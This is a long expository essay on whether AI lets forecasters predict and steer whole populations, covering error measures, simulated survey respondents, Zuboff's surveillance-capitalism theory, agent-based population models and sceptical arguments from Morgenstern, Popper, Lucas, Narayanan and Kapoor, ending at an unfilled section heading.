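# Predicting and steering whole populations with AI, and what it means for self-government

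## What it means to predict, steer and govern a population

Governments, companies and political campaigns forecast how large groups of people will vote, what they will buy and where they will move. For most of the twentieth century, forecasters relied on surveys, official records and fairly simple statistics. They now also use machine learning, in which a computer program finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases. Since about 2023, some have also used language models, the technology behind chatbots, in place of the people whose opinions they want to know. Forecasters usually try to predict aggregate behaviour, which is what a group does in total (a vote share, a sales volume, a number of arrivals), rather than what each member does.

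Some of the same organisations also try to steer populations, which means deliberately changing their aggregate behaviour towards an outcome the steerer has chosen. People disagree about whether AI makes prediction or steering effective enough to matter for democracy. They often mistake evidence that a computer can predict a population's behaviour for evidence that the computer's owner can change it.

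### Predicting a person, predicting a total, changing a total

Predicting a person means saying what that particular individual will do. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually thorough attempt, a competition in which 147 researchers used data that ended in 2020 to predict which residents of the Netherlands aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some models used a survey that asked people about their plans, and others used government registers covering the families, finances, homes and social networks of about six million people. The best register model correctly identified 64% of the people who had a child, but 45% of the people it predicted would have one did not.

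Predicting a total means estimating how many people in a group, or what share of them, will do something. Time's *The Press Final Returns* reported that the pollster George Gallup came within 0.8 percentage points of the popular vote in the 1960 presidential election, one of the closest in American history. He did this without knowing how most individual Americans would vote.

Changing a total means making the share differ from what it would otherwise have been. In August and September 2024, David Rand of Cornell University and his colleagues had 2,306 US citizens talk to a chatbot instructed to raise support for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, the chatbot also tried to make participants more likely to vote if they already favoured its candidate, and less likely if they favoured the opponent. In an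 experiment like this, researchers can look for a shift in the group's average without forecasting anything.

A model that is good at one of these tasks may be bad at the others. Suppose a model correctly predicts how 94% of people vote in an evenly split election, and every mistake counts a conservative as a liberal. It is right about most individuals but overstates the liberal share by six points. The Dutch register model shows the opposite pattern. Of every 1,000 residents in the register, about 150 had a child. The model identified 96 of them, missed 54, and wrongly identified about 78 others. It was wrong about some 130 people, but its total of roughly 174 was only 24 too high because the misses and false alarms partly offset each other.

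Neither sort of accuracy gives anyone the means to change the outcome. A forecaster can use any clue that correlates with the outcome, but someone who wants to change it needs a cause they can act on. In the Dutch survey, the most valuable clue was whether people said they intended to have children, and a model using only that answer came fairly close to the winner. A ministry that wanted more births would learn little from this, because it still would not know what changes people's intentions. Wisconsin's education department had a similar problem. From 2012 to 2023 it gave schools an estimate of each pupil's chance of graduating on time, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that it gave them no guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what they did.

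Steering a population does not require good prediction. A campaign can show an advertisement to a randomly chosen half of a large group and find that support is one percentage point higher in that half afterwards, without being able to identify anyone who changed sides.

Prediction and steering overlap on digital platforms. When a system predicts that a viewer will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the viewer more likely to watch it. This is an example of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning, where the platform discovers what people already prefer, from steering, where it pushes them towards behaviour that suits its objectives. Both produce accurate forecasts, so accuracy alone does not show whether a platform learned people's preferences or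 steered their behaviour.

### Measures of error

Researchers report errors on these tasks in four main ways. One is the percentage-point error, which is the difference between a predicted share and the actual one. A forecast of 52% for a party that gets 49% is off by three points.

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) summarises many such misses. It is the square root of the average squared miss, so a single large miss counts for more than several small ones. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* that a random poll of 100 people has an RMSE of about 4.9 points on a question that splits 60 to 40, and that quadrupling the sample halves the RMSE.

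R² is the proportion of the variation among units, such as districts, that a model's predictions account for. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. *Electoral Intelligence* (2026), which models party support in Swedish municipalities, reports an R² of 0.98 on the data used to build the model and 0.9 in an out-of-sample test, which uses municipalities left out of that data. The 0.9 is the better guide to how well the model predicts, because the model could not have seen those outcomes when it was built. But large parties tend to be large almost everywhere, so a model can have a high R² and still miss the few percentage points that decide who governs.

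F1 applies to yes-or-no predictions about individuals. It combines recall, the share of real cases that the model finds, with precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best Dutch register model has a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, which give an F1 score of 0.59. Its accuracy of about 87% makes it look better than it is, because 85% of people in the register had no child. A rule that predicted no births at all would be right 85% of the time but have an F1 of zero. F1 also tends to be higher when the event is more common, which is one reason the best survey model reached 0.76 in a group where 22% had a child.

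### Why totals can be predictable when people are not

People are hard to predict partly because of chance. Sivak and colleagues simulated the luck involved in conception, pregnancy and contraception, and estimated that it alone would cap the F1 score of any model based on register data at somewhere between 0.88 and 0.96. In a large population, this kind of luck mostly averages out, because some couples conceive sooner than expected and others later.

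If a share p of people would answer yes to a yes-or-no question, and each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0, a single answer varies around p with variance p(1 − p). If the individual errors are independent, the average over the n people predicted has variance p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

A shared error does not shrink. It is a mistake that affects many individual predictions in the same direction, so that adding them up leaves it in place. If b is the size of the shared error, then

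total error = √(b² + p(1 − p)/n)

The mean square error of an estimate equals its variance plus its squared bias, a decomposition survey statisticians have long used. The two parts add as squares because random errors up and down cancel out on average, so the product of the random error and the bias averages to zero.

Suppose that opinion is evenly divided, so p = 0.5, and that the predictions lean six points towards one side.

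| People predicted (n) | Random error alone (points) | Total error with b = 6 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 6.0 |
| 50,000 | 0.2 | 6.0 |

Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 50,000 improves the estimate by 0.4 points. A random sample of about 70 real people, if it had no shared error, would be as accurate as an unlimited number of these predictions. A forecaster who knew the shared error, b, could subtract it, but forecasters can measure b only after the votes are counted, and it may be different at the next election.

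In opinion polls, the shared error comes partly from common practices and common lists of whom to call, which is how *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) defines bias in US election polls. It also comes from the people who never answer. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) examines a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters made more than 190,000 calls to more than 113,000 voters and got 1,532 respondents, a response rate of about 1.4%. They published a margin of sampling error of 2.8 points. If they had known nothing about the other 98.6%, the total margin of error under Dominitz and Manski's formula would be about 49 points. Pollsters do know something about the people who don't respond, and weighting demographic groups to their true size removes some of the bias, but it can't remove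 the bias that arises when the people who answer differ from others in their own group.

Language models have shared errors as well, probably because they learn from much the same public record. Bang and colleagues measured how many random respondents each of sixteen models could match in accuracy. On 961 questions from older surveys, the best model matched 23 respondents and all sixteen together matched 25. If their errors had been unrelated, together they would have matched 207. Simulating more voters with one model doesn't help either. *General Decision Models* (2026) describes a simulation of the 2024 US presidential election that used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to play some 332,000 voters. The simulation still overstated Harris's share by an average of 2.3 points across the states.

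### From the opinion poll to the simulated voter

George Gallup's organisation, which began polling in the 1930s, was the first to forecast US presidential elections accurately from samples of voters. In February 1959 an advertising man named Ed Greenfield opened a more ambitious company in New York, the Simulmatics Corporation, which lasted about ten years. Its founders believed that with enough data and good enough code they could simulate every mind and then direct it with targeted messages, the historian Jill Lepore writes in *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future*, an extract published by History News Network. A team under the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool sorted American voters into 480 types, such as rural Midwestern Protestant women on lower incomes, and political issues into 52 clusters. The surveys behind the types covered more than 100,000 voters, according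 to The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine* (2018). John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign used the simulation to explore questions such as what would happen if he took a stronger stand on civil rights or spoke more about his Catholicism, but publicly denied using it. One prominent social scientist compared the project to the atomic bomb. Simmons and Hare (2023) judge in *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* that the computers of the day were far too weak to simulate voters, and Lepore considers most of the results common sense.

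The consultancy Cambridge Analytica revived the ambition in the 2010s with personal data. An app by the Cambridge academic Aleksandr Kogan collected Facebook data from about 300,000 users and, through them, from their friends, perhaps 87 million people in all. The company matched profiles of some 30 million American voters to electoral and consumer records, predicted their personalities and party leanings, and grouped them for microtargeting, which means using data about people to choose a different message for each person or small group. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), later examined the firm's methods. It found mostly off-the-shelf software, predictions that were probably much less accurate for new people than for those in the training data, and staff who doubted the company's publicity. The firm had no part in the 2016 Brexit referendum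 beyond some initial enquiries, and the ICO could not determine whether any specific campaign had used the Facebook data. The ICO was investigating how the firm handled data and did not measure whether any advertisement changed a vote. Meanwhile ordinary polling was getting harder, as the response rate in telephone polls like those of the Pew Research Center fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2016. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues published a test of a possible substitute called the simulated respondent, which is a language model told to answer as a person with a given profile. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) treats their work as the foundation of the field, and cites later studies in which simulated answers matched some averages in real surveys but not the spread of opinion or the relationships between answers.

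### What self-government means

A people governs itself when it makes its binding decisions through procedures that give its members an equal say. A law or an election result also binds those who voted against it, and democratic legitimacy is the authority of a collective decision to bind them.

One requirement is an equal say, meaning that no member's vote or voice counts for more than another's when the group decides. Holding elections does not guarantee this. Spicer (2020) recalls in *The People Machine* that only white men with property, about 8% of the population, could vote when the United States was founded in 1776, although the new state claimed its authority from the people as a whole. Many theorists extend the requirement to the stage before the vote, when citizens set the agenda and try to persuade one another.

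The other idea is freedom from domination. People are dominated when someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. A tenant whose landlord can evict her on a whim is dominated even if he is kind and never does so, because she still has reason to keep on his good side. In politics, freedom from domination requires that anyone with power over citizens answer to them, for instance through elections, courts and laws that they can contest. A country can meet one requirement and fail the other. Its citizens may have equal votes while a stronger neighbour could annul the result at will, or its laws may protect everyone from arbitrary power but give some people two votes and others one.

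## The case that AI makes whole populations steerable

Online companies routinely record what their users do, predict how they will respond to a change, try the change on some of them and extend it to the rest if it works. People who think AI makes whole populations steerable expect the same routine to work on elections and other collective decisions. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

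1. Behaviour leaves data. Searches, purchases, journeys and even pauses over a video become records.
2. Models turn the data into forecasts of how groups will respond to a message, a price or a new page layout.
3. A platform can test many variants and keep what works, without understanding why it works.
4. Small shifts decide close contests, so the effect on most people can be slight or nil.
5. Therefore, whoever controls this loop of recording, forecasting and testing can decide collective outcomes.

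### Zuboff's theory of instrumentarian power

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, has given the best-known account of this loop. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (2019) she traces it to Google, which at first used its logs of people's searches only to improve its search engine. After the dot-com crash, under pressure from investors, the company began using the logs to predict which advertisements people would click. Its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. Zuboff uses the term "behavioral surplus" for the data a company collects beyond what it needs to improve its service. Companies use this surplus to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to other businesses.

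She argues that competition to sell better predictions drove companies to collect more data, and then more varied data, from people's homes, cars, voices and faces. Eventually, in her account, they found that the surest way to predict behaviour was to shape it. One of her examples is the mobile game Pokémon Go, which had players search real streets for virtual creatures and directed them to restaurants and shops that had paid for visitors. In such cases, a company that has promised customers to a client can make its prediction come true by steering people there.

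Zuboff calls this power "instrumentarian" because it measures people's behaviour with instruments such as phones and sensors, then uses that behaviour as an instrument for someone else's ends. Unlike a totalitarian government, a company with this power does not need to frighten people or change their beliefs. It only needs them to act as its customers want, whatever their motives. In *Caveat Usor*, a later essay, she compares the method to natural selection because companies vary what people see and reinforce the profitable responses. She thinks the method depends on people not noticing it, and cites research in which people who thought through the consequences of their actions were best at resisting persuasion. She blames a business model rather than digital technology itself.

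In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (2022), Zuboff extends the theory to elections and concludes that these methods tipped the 2016 US presidential election to Donald Trump. She relies on Channel 4 News's investigation of leaked Trump campaign files on almost 200 million voters. The campaign had marked some of them, including 3.5 million Black citizens, for "deterrence", meaning it wanted them not to vote. It sent them Facebook advertisements attacking Hillary Clinton.

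Black turnout fell by 5.3 percentage points in 2016 in swing states, where the campaign reportedly concentrated its targeting, but it also fell by 4.3 points in the other states. The targeting might explain the difference of about one point, though the two groups of states differed in other ways too. Zuboff also cites a Milwaukee precinct where only 206 of the 636 people marked for deterrence voted. The campaign may have marked people who were already unlikely to vote, in which case it predicted their behaviour well without necessarily changing it.

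### Simulating a population before acting on it

The companies Zuboff describes learn by experimenting on real people. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) want to let governments experiment on simulated people first. Chopra (2025), in *Large Population Models*, describes software that simulates the 8.4 million residents of New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic. It is an agent-based model, which means that it consists of many artificial people who follow rules and affect one another. Each has an age, an occupation, an income and a state of health, as well as contacts at home, at work and elsewhere. At every step, the program calculates

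next state of a person = f(current state, influence of contacts, own decision, surroundings)

and then adds up the results to get totals such as new infections or the unemployment rate.

A language model supplies the decisions. Asking it about each of 8.4 million people would cost too much, so Chopra sorts them into archetypes, such as people in their thirties with a certain income and type of job. The program asks the model several times what a member of each archetype would do, not what any particular New Yorker would do. If the answer is "stay at home" seven times out of ten, the program gives everyone in that group a 70% chance of staying at home. With 100 archetypes, two decisions and ten answers to each, it needs 2,000 queries per step instead of millions.

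Chopra also built the model so that it can calculate how much a total would change if any input changed slightly. He reports that this takes ten seconds, compared with 5,000 hours in a conventional model. If the simulation is right, someone who wanted to steer the population could use this calculation to find which inputs to change for the largest effect.

The builders have public purposes in mind. Chopra and others earlier used an agent-based model to study delaying second vaccine doses, and Chopra writes that the results informed policy in several countries. MIT Media Lab's *Large Population Models*, a short statement of the project's aims, calls the goal "Population AI". It puts the cost of simulating a country at a few thousand dollars and proposes adding live data from sources such as contact-tracing apps and India's digital payment system. Other researchers are more ambitious, as the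 title *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) indicates.

Chopra's proposal for protecting privacy would do little to prevent steering, because someone steering a population needs only the total of people's private values, which the proposal would still provide. Each person's phone would split a private value, such as whether its owner is infected, into random-looking pieces and share them with other phones. Together the phones could compute the total without revealing anyone's value.

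### Why an average response is enough

Those who argue that AI makes whole populations steerable can accept the common criticism that predictive models misjudge individuals. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who shares their concern about prediction and control, writes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* that an AI prediction about him really means he belongs to a class of people who behave a certain way on average.

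A platform can steer a population without knowing which people it will influence. If a new version of a notice raises the share of people who sign a petition from 30% to 31%, a platform that shows it to a million people gains about 10,000 signatures. Zuboff quotes the chief data scientist of a drugstore chain as saying that even if a technique works on just 5% of people, it has made them do something they otherwise wouldn't have done. He was describing his own company's methods, though, and the 5% was not a measurement.

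Better knowledge of individuals can still make steering stronger. *Performative Power* (2022) uses a simple mathematical model to show that a monopoly has the most power to change people's behaviour when it can tailor its decisions to each of them. Poor individual predictions therefore limit how far a firm can steer people, but don't make steering impossible.

Supporters also expect the technology to improve quickly. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if exponential progress continues, which he said was not certain. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that AI could be used to run swarms of agents that imitate human social behaviour and adapt as they go. The operator of such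 a swarm would not need to own a platform to test messages on it and keep the successful ones.

It is less clear how soon this will happen or how much difference it will make. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines the threat in Africa, finds that the components of fully autonomous swarms are emerging, but that nobody has yet shown such swarms to be in wide use. As AI becomes more capable in general, its ability to steer people may not improve as much, because even better political messages have to compete for people's attention, and many of those people will have made up their minds.

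### The best reply to each premise

Behaviour does leave data (premise 1), but the data often arrive too late or are of the wrong kind. Chopra gives the example of phone records during the pandemic. A drop in movement could have meant that isolation rules were working, or that economic hardship had changed people's working hours. Contact-tracing apps could have provided more detail, but they reached only 21% of the US population at their peak. In an election, the secret ballot hides the most important behaviour. An American campaign can find out from public records whether someone voted, but not for whom.

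Forecasts of how groups will respond (premise 2) face an objection that economists call the Lucas critique. People adapt when a policy changes, so past patterns may not hold under the new one. Chopra tries to meet this objection by simulating people's decisions directly, but his forecasts then depend on whether a language model's outputs match the decisions real people would make. His program also draws each person's decision separately, whereas real households often decide together whether to isolate or how to spend a government payment. The simulated totals can therefore be wrong even if the average for each archetype is right.

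The argument depends most on premise 3, that a platform can test variants and keep what works. By running randomised trials, a platform could steer people with few records and no forecasting model. Even excellent forecasts would not show it what to change if it had no evidence about causes.

The strongest objection is that a trial can select only for what the platform measures. A shop can count purchases within hours, but a campaign can't see how each person voted, and the election happens only once. A campaign that picks the advertisement with the most clicks may therefore not be picking the one that would win the most votes.

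Trials also need many people to detect small effects. An experimenter needs about 39,000 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 51% at the usual 5% significance level. According to Zuboff, the Trump campaign used nearly six million versions of its advertisements. Even if it had divided the almost 200 million voters in its files among those versions, each would have reached only about 33 people. Software can pool results from advertisements that share a picture or a phrase, but the campaign had no way to learn before election day which advertisements kept people at home. Premise 3 is most convincing for a very large platform that wants to change something it can observe, such as what people buy.

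Small shifts can decide close contests (premise 4). If a candidate trails by one percentage point in a two-way race, slightly more than 0.5% of voters can reverse the result by switching sides. But most contests are not that close, and someone trying to steer the outcome may not know in advance which ones will be. Opponents also campaign, and if both sides use the same methods, the effects may largely cancel out.

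The conclusion that whoever controls the loop can decide the outcome assumes that nobody else can interfere. But people can leave a platform, competitors can run their own loops, and governments can regulate all of these loops. *Performative Power* shows that a firm with little power to change behaviour can do no better than ordinary prediction, so a good model alone does not let a firm steer anyone. Zuboff writes that instrumentarian power is available to own or rent, so a candidate's opponent may be able to rent it too. She also thinks democracies still have the authority to abolish surveillance capitalism. The premises better support the weaker conclusion that someone who controls a large loop could change the result of some close contests if nobody effectively opposed them.

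### What would count against the view

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a way to test how far a platform can steer people. They measure its performative power, the largest average change in people's behaviour that it could cause by changing its algorithm. Researchers can use the measure to judge in advance whether a platform could plausibly cause a particular change, or to estimate the effect of something it has already done. If the largest platforms had very little performative power over how people vote, the case that elections can be steered would be much weaker.

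High performative power would not prove that AI makes whole populations steerable, however, because the measure averages how far each person moves, regardless of direction. An algorithm that pushed half of its users to the left and half to the right could have high performative power and leave the vote share unchanged.

Large randomised trials would count against the view that AI makes whole populations steerable if the variants that won one trial did no better than the others in the next, or if their effects faded before people voted. The view would also be weaker if the overall result stayed the same whenever two rivals used the same methods. The argument from rising capability would be weaker if newer, more capable models changed people's views no more than older ones did. Large population models would be of little use for steering if they could not forecast the effects of policies that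 their builders had not used to calibrate them.

Zuboff's version can be tested further, because she holds that the methods work by escaping people's notice. If people who knew how a company was steering them responded as strongly as people who didn't, she would be wrong about why the methods work, though the methods would be no less effective.

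## The case that societies resist prediction and control

Many economists, philosophers and political scientists doubt that anyone can forecast or manage a society as closely as Zuboff fears and Chopra hopes. Most of their reasons predate machine learning. Some would make a population hard to forecast without making it hard to influence. Another, that campaigns rarely change votes, would make elections easier to forecast if true.

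### Morgenstern on published forecasts

In 1928 the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern published a book arguing that economic forecasting was impossible in principle. He had written it at Harvard, whose Economic Service was trying to forecast business conditions from regular patterns in a set of curves. According to Robert Leonard's *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory* (2010), Morgenstern thought that economic samples were too small and too mixed for statistical inference, and that the processes behind prices were too irregular to yield more than loose laws. He also argued that people react to forecasts, so an economic forecast, unlike an astronomical one, can change what it predicts.

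Suppose a respected institute announces that wheat will be expensive in the spring. Traders who believe it buy wheat now, which raises the price now, and sell in the spring, when the price was supposed to peak. Morgenstern held that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Walter Friedman's *Fortune Tellers*, 2014). He compared forecasting to Professor Moriarty's contest with Sherlock Holmes, in which each man tries to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too. He thought adding more people would make the problem worse.

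Morgenstern's argument applies only to forecasts that the people concerned know about, so it doesn't apply to a retailer that keeps its sales forecast to itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount how the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. People's reactions don't always make a public forecast wrong. Drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it, but a platform's video recommendations can be self-fulfilling. Even when reactions work against a forecast, the forecaster can in principle allow for them, as Grunberg, Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in 1954.

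Morgenstern's argument therefore does not rule out prediction or steering. If anything, it supports steering, since anyone whose forecasts change behaviour can influence people by publishing them. Better models could also weaken the argument by estimating how people will react to a forecast. His complaint about small samples is now weaker for purchases and journeys, which companies record by the million, but not for recessions or presidential elections, which are still rare.

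The comparison with Holmes and Moriarty is harder to answer, because some people do want to defeat the forecaster. In the game theory that Morgenstern later developed with John von Neumann, players in such a contest choose at random with fixed probabilities, so an opponent may know the odds without knowing the choice. That protects a single player, but if thousands of people chose this way independently, a forecaster who knew the odds could predict quite well how many would make each choice.

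### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper aimed his argument at Marxism and other theories that claim to have found laws of historical development. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the version in the 1957 preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism*. Its core is two premises and a conclusion:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
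2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper defended the second premise by arguing that people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow. Anyone who had understood in 1957 exactly how the internet would work would already have invented it. He also claimed to have proved that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

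Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what nobody knows yet, then nobody knows it, but this doesn't show that any important discoveries lie ahead. People can also foresee the general shape of an invention without its details, as some did with television at the start of the twentieth century. These objections weaken Popper's claim to have a logical refutation much more than they weaken his practical point, and the article concedes that things nobody yet knows will probably influence history.

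Popper's argument counts against forecasts over decades, during which new discoveries may change how people live. It has little force against a forecast of next month's election, which is unlikely to depend on a discovery that nobody has yet made. According to *Revisiting Popper* (2009), Popper accepted small-scale intervention but rejected the ambition to predict and re-engineer a whole society. He also accepted predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions, which the Mises Institute summarises as "if you want A, do B". A platform that runs a randomised trial is testing such a prediction, so Popper's argument does not rule out short-term steering.

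Better models can't remove the limit on long-range forecasts if Popper was right that a predictor cannot foresee its own future results. They may even tighten that limit, because if AI systems make discoveries faster than people do, a forecast that leaves those discoveries out will go out of date sooner.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas raised the objection that bears most directly on steering in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economic models consist of rules describing how people decide, such as how much of their income to spend. People's best decisions depend on what they expect, and a change of policy alters what they should expect, so it also alters the rules in the model.

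Inflation was one of his examples. In a simplified version of his model,

output above trend = s × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose s is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2%, so people expect 2%. In years when inflation happened to reach 4%, output was 1% above trend. An analyst who sees this pattern tells the government that permanent inflation of 4% will keep output 1% above trend. The government tries it, people come to expect 4%, and output returns to trend. The analyst had described the past correctly, and the pattern would have kept producing good forecasts if the government had not tried to exploit it.

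The value of s depends on policy too. Sellers in Lucas's model see the price of their own goods rise but can't tell whether demand for those goods has grown or all prices are going up. How strongly they respond is proportional to

θ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If the two are equal, θ is one half. If erratic policy triples σ², θ falls to one quarter, and each surprise has half as much effect as before. A government that surprises people more often gets less out of each surprise.

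People who anticipate a policy do not always resist it, and their foresight can make them easier to steer. Lucas also considered a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Suppose, using his figures, that a firm whose capital costs 14% a year buys a $100 machine that loses 15% of its value in a year. Using the machine for that year costs the firm $114 − $85 = $29. A permanent 10% credit reduces this only to $26.10, because the credit also lowers the resale value of used machines. A credit for this year alone reduces it to $17.60, because next year the used machine will compete with new ones sold at full price. The temporary credit saves the firm about four times as much, so the firm has far more reason to buy now. For a credit that firms expected to be absent for five years on average and then available for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times the standard estimate, though he thought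 delays in investment would reduce the ratio somewhat.

Lucas praised economists' short-term forecasts and thought his critique only occasionally mattered for them. He ruled out using a model fitted under one policy to work out the effects of another, which is how a government might choose its method of steering. He did not rule out steering itself, and thought economists could hope to forecast responses to rules everyone understood, but not to policies that relied on fooling people. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast citizens' responses "must take the latter into their confidence", and noted that this suits a preference for democratic decisions.

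The companies Zuboff describes, by contrast, depend on people not noticing that they are being steered. These companies don't need the kind of forecast Lucas criticized if they measure each response in a trial. But his critique can apply again when a company extends the trial to everyone. A shop that secretly offers a discount to 1% of its customers learns how they respond to an unexpected bargain. If it then offers regular discounts to all its customers, they may learn to wait for the next discount.

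Machine learning alone does not make predictions reliable under new conditions. In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) trained neural networks on data from simulated economies and tested them in conditions outside that data. The networks were accurate under familiar conditions, but after extreme shocks their errors were up to about 40 times as large, and the most flexible networks did worst. When Xu also trained them on simulated data from rare conditions and other policies, their errors under a new policy fell by a factor of 10 to 280 in the economies where that policy had moved conditions outside the familiar range. This worked because the simulator that supplied the extra data also supplied the correct answers, but no simulator of a real society is known to be right.

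As a partial remedy, economists combine data on how people responded to past surprise announcements about interest rates to estimate what a different policy would have done. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) explains that this version of the method is robust to the Lucas critique because the announcements change the whole expected path of interest rates at once. The method works only if policy affects people solely through the path they expect. For this reason, *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) calls its related result "a scope condition rather than a resolution" of the critique. The condition would fail if, for example, people trusted a central bank less after it changed its rule, even though they expected the same interest rates.

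### The claim that campaigns cancel out

Many political scientists claim that general-election campaigns rarely change how people vote. One reason they give is that most voters already have a party or a firm opinion. Another is that in a major contest each side can afford to answer the other, so any effects of their campaigns mostly cancel out.

If results are stable because voters' minds are made up, even an unopposed campaign will achieve little, but if they are stable because the campaigns cancel out, each campaign may be powerful. Suppose either candidate would gain two points by campaigning alone. When both campaign, the result is the same as if neither had, but a candidate who stopped would lose two points. A stable result therefore doesn't show that voters are hard to move, which is why field experiments on campaign effects matter. Cancellation also doesn't protect against a platform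 that favours one candidate and has no rival of its size.

If campaigns make little difference, votes are hard to steer but easier to predict, because a forecaster can rely on party loyalty and the state of the economy months before the election. This seems to conflict with Morgenstern's view that people react strongly to what they read, but a voter gains little by reconsidering, whereas traders can make money by acting on a forecast. The claim about campaigns is weaker outside general elections, because voters in a primary can't choose by party and many people have no settled view on the subject of a referendum.

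A better model could weaken the claim that societies resist control by finding arguments that persuade people whose views had seemed settled, at least if the opposing side did not have the same model.

### Narayanan and Kapoor against predictive decisions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to organisations using predictions about people to make decisions about them. They set out their case with two colleagues in *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). One of its examples is COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. The paper lists seven flaws in this use of prediction that they think better design cannot easily fix. Several of these flaws also affect forecasts of a whole population.

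| Flaw | Does it affect forecasts of totals? |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Yes: a turnout forecast does not show how to raise turnout |
| The data measure the wrong thing | Yes: clicks are not votes |
| The training data differ from the cases the model meets | Yes: this can cause a shared error |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Partly: individual luck averages out, but a shock that hits everyone does not |
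| Accuracy differs between social groups | Partly: errors may offset in the total while each group's share is wrong |
| People cannot properly contest the decision | No, unless someone uses the forecast to decide about them |
| People change their behaviour to get a better score | Rarely: one person barely moves a total, though an organised group can |

So the objection about contesting decisions is about individuals, and the objection about gaming a score is mostly about individuals too. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, replies that predictive AI usually does better than the inconsistent and biased human judgment it replaces. That is a good reason to compare the two before rejecting a system, but greater accuracy would not give a defendant a better way to challenge a score.

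Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly in *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project* that virtually every attempt to predict the social future, from a child's schooling to geopolitical events, has met strong limits. The apparent exception was a series of papers reporting that AI predicted civil wars far better than older methods. Narayanan and Kapoor found errors in every paper that claimed this advantage, and once they corrected the errors, AI did no better than 20-year-old methods. Their later book, as quoted in Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype*, concludes that predictive AI "will likely never work".

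The civil-war result is a good reason to distrust reports of a breakthrough, but a method that only matches an older one can still predict. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) argues that poor scores show that an outcome is unpredictable only if researchers can rule out other explanations, such as too little data or missing information about the people concerned. In the Dutch competition to predict births, even the best register model scored far below the highest score that chance would allow, so most of its shortfall may have had other causes. Gallup's 1960 forecast shows that at least some totals can be predicted to within a point.

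If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limits of prediction, their argument applies to some kinds of prediction, and more data or better models may weaken it. It doesn't apply to steering, because steering doesn't depend on predicting individuals. Their point that people can predict an outcome without knowing what to change would hold even if the predictions were perfect.

### Findings that would weaken the sceptics' case

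Forecasters could test Morgenstern's argument by publishing a random selection of their forecasts and withholding the rest. If the published forecasts were as accurate as the withheld ones, without any allowance for people's reactions, those reactions would matter less than he thought. Popper's argument would be in doubt if forecasters repeatedly and correctly described, decades ahead, how discoveries that nobody had yet made would change a society. A few successes would be weak evidence, because so many people make such forecasts that some will be right by luck.

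The Lucas critique would matter less in practice if models built only on data from before a series of real reforms correctly forecast the effects of each one. The forecasts would have to be on record before the reforms and be more accurate than a simple continuation of past trends.

It would count against both reasons for thinking that campaigns rarely matter if researchers found that a campaign had changed how people planned to vote, and that the change lasted until election day even though the opponent used equally good tools. Narayanan and Kapoor's broader claim would look weaker if predictions kept improving towards the limit set by chance as researchers added data. It would also look weaker if AI clearly beat older methods at predicting civil wars in tests without the errors that Narayanan and Kapoor found.

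## The case that predicted preferences can serve democracy

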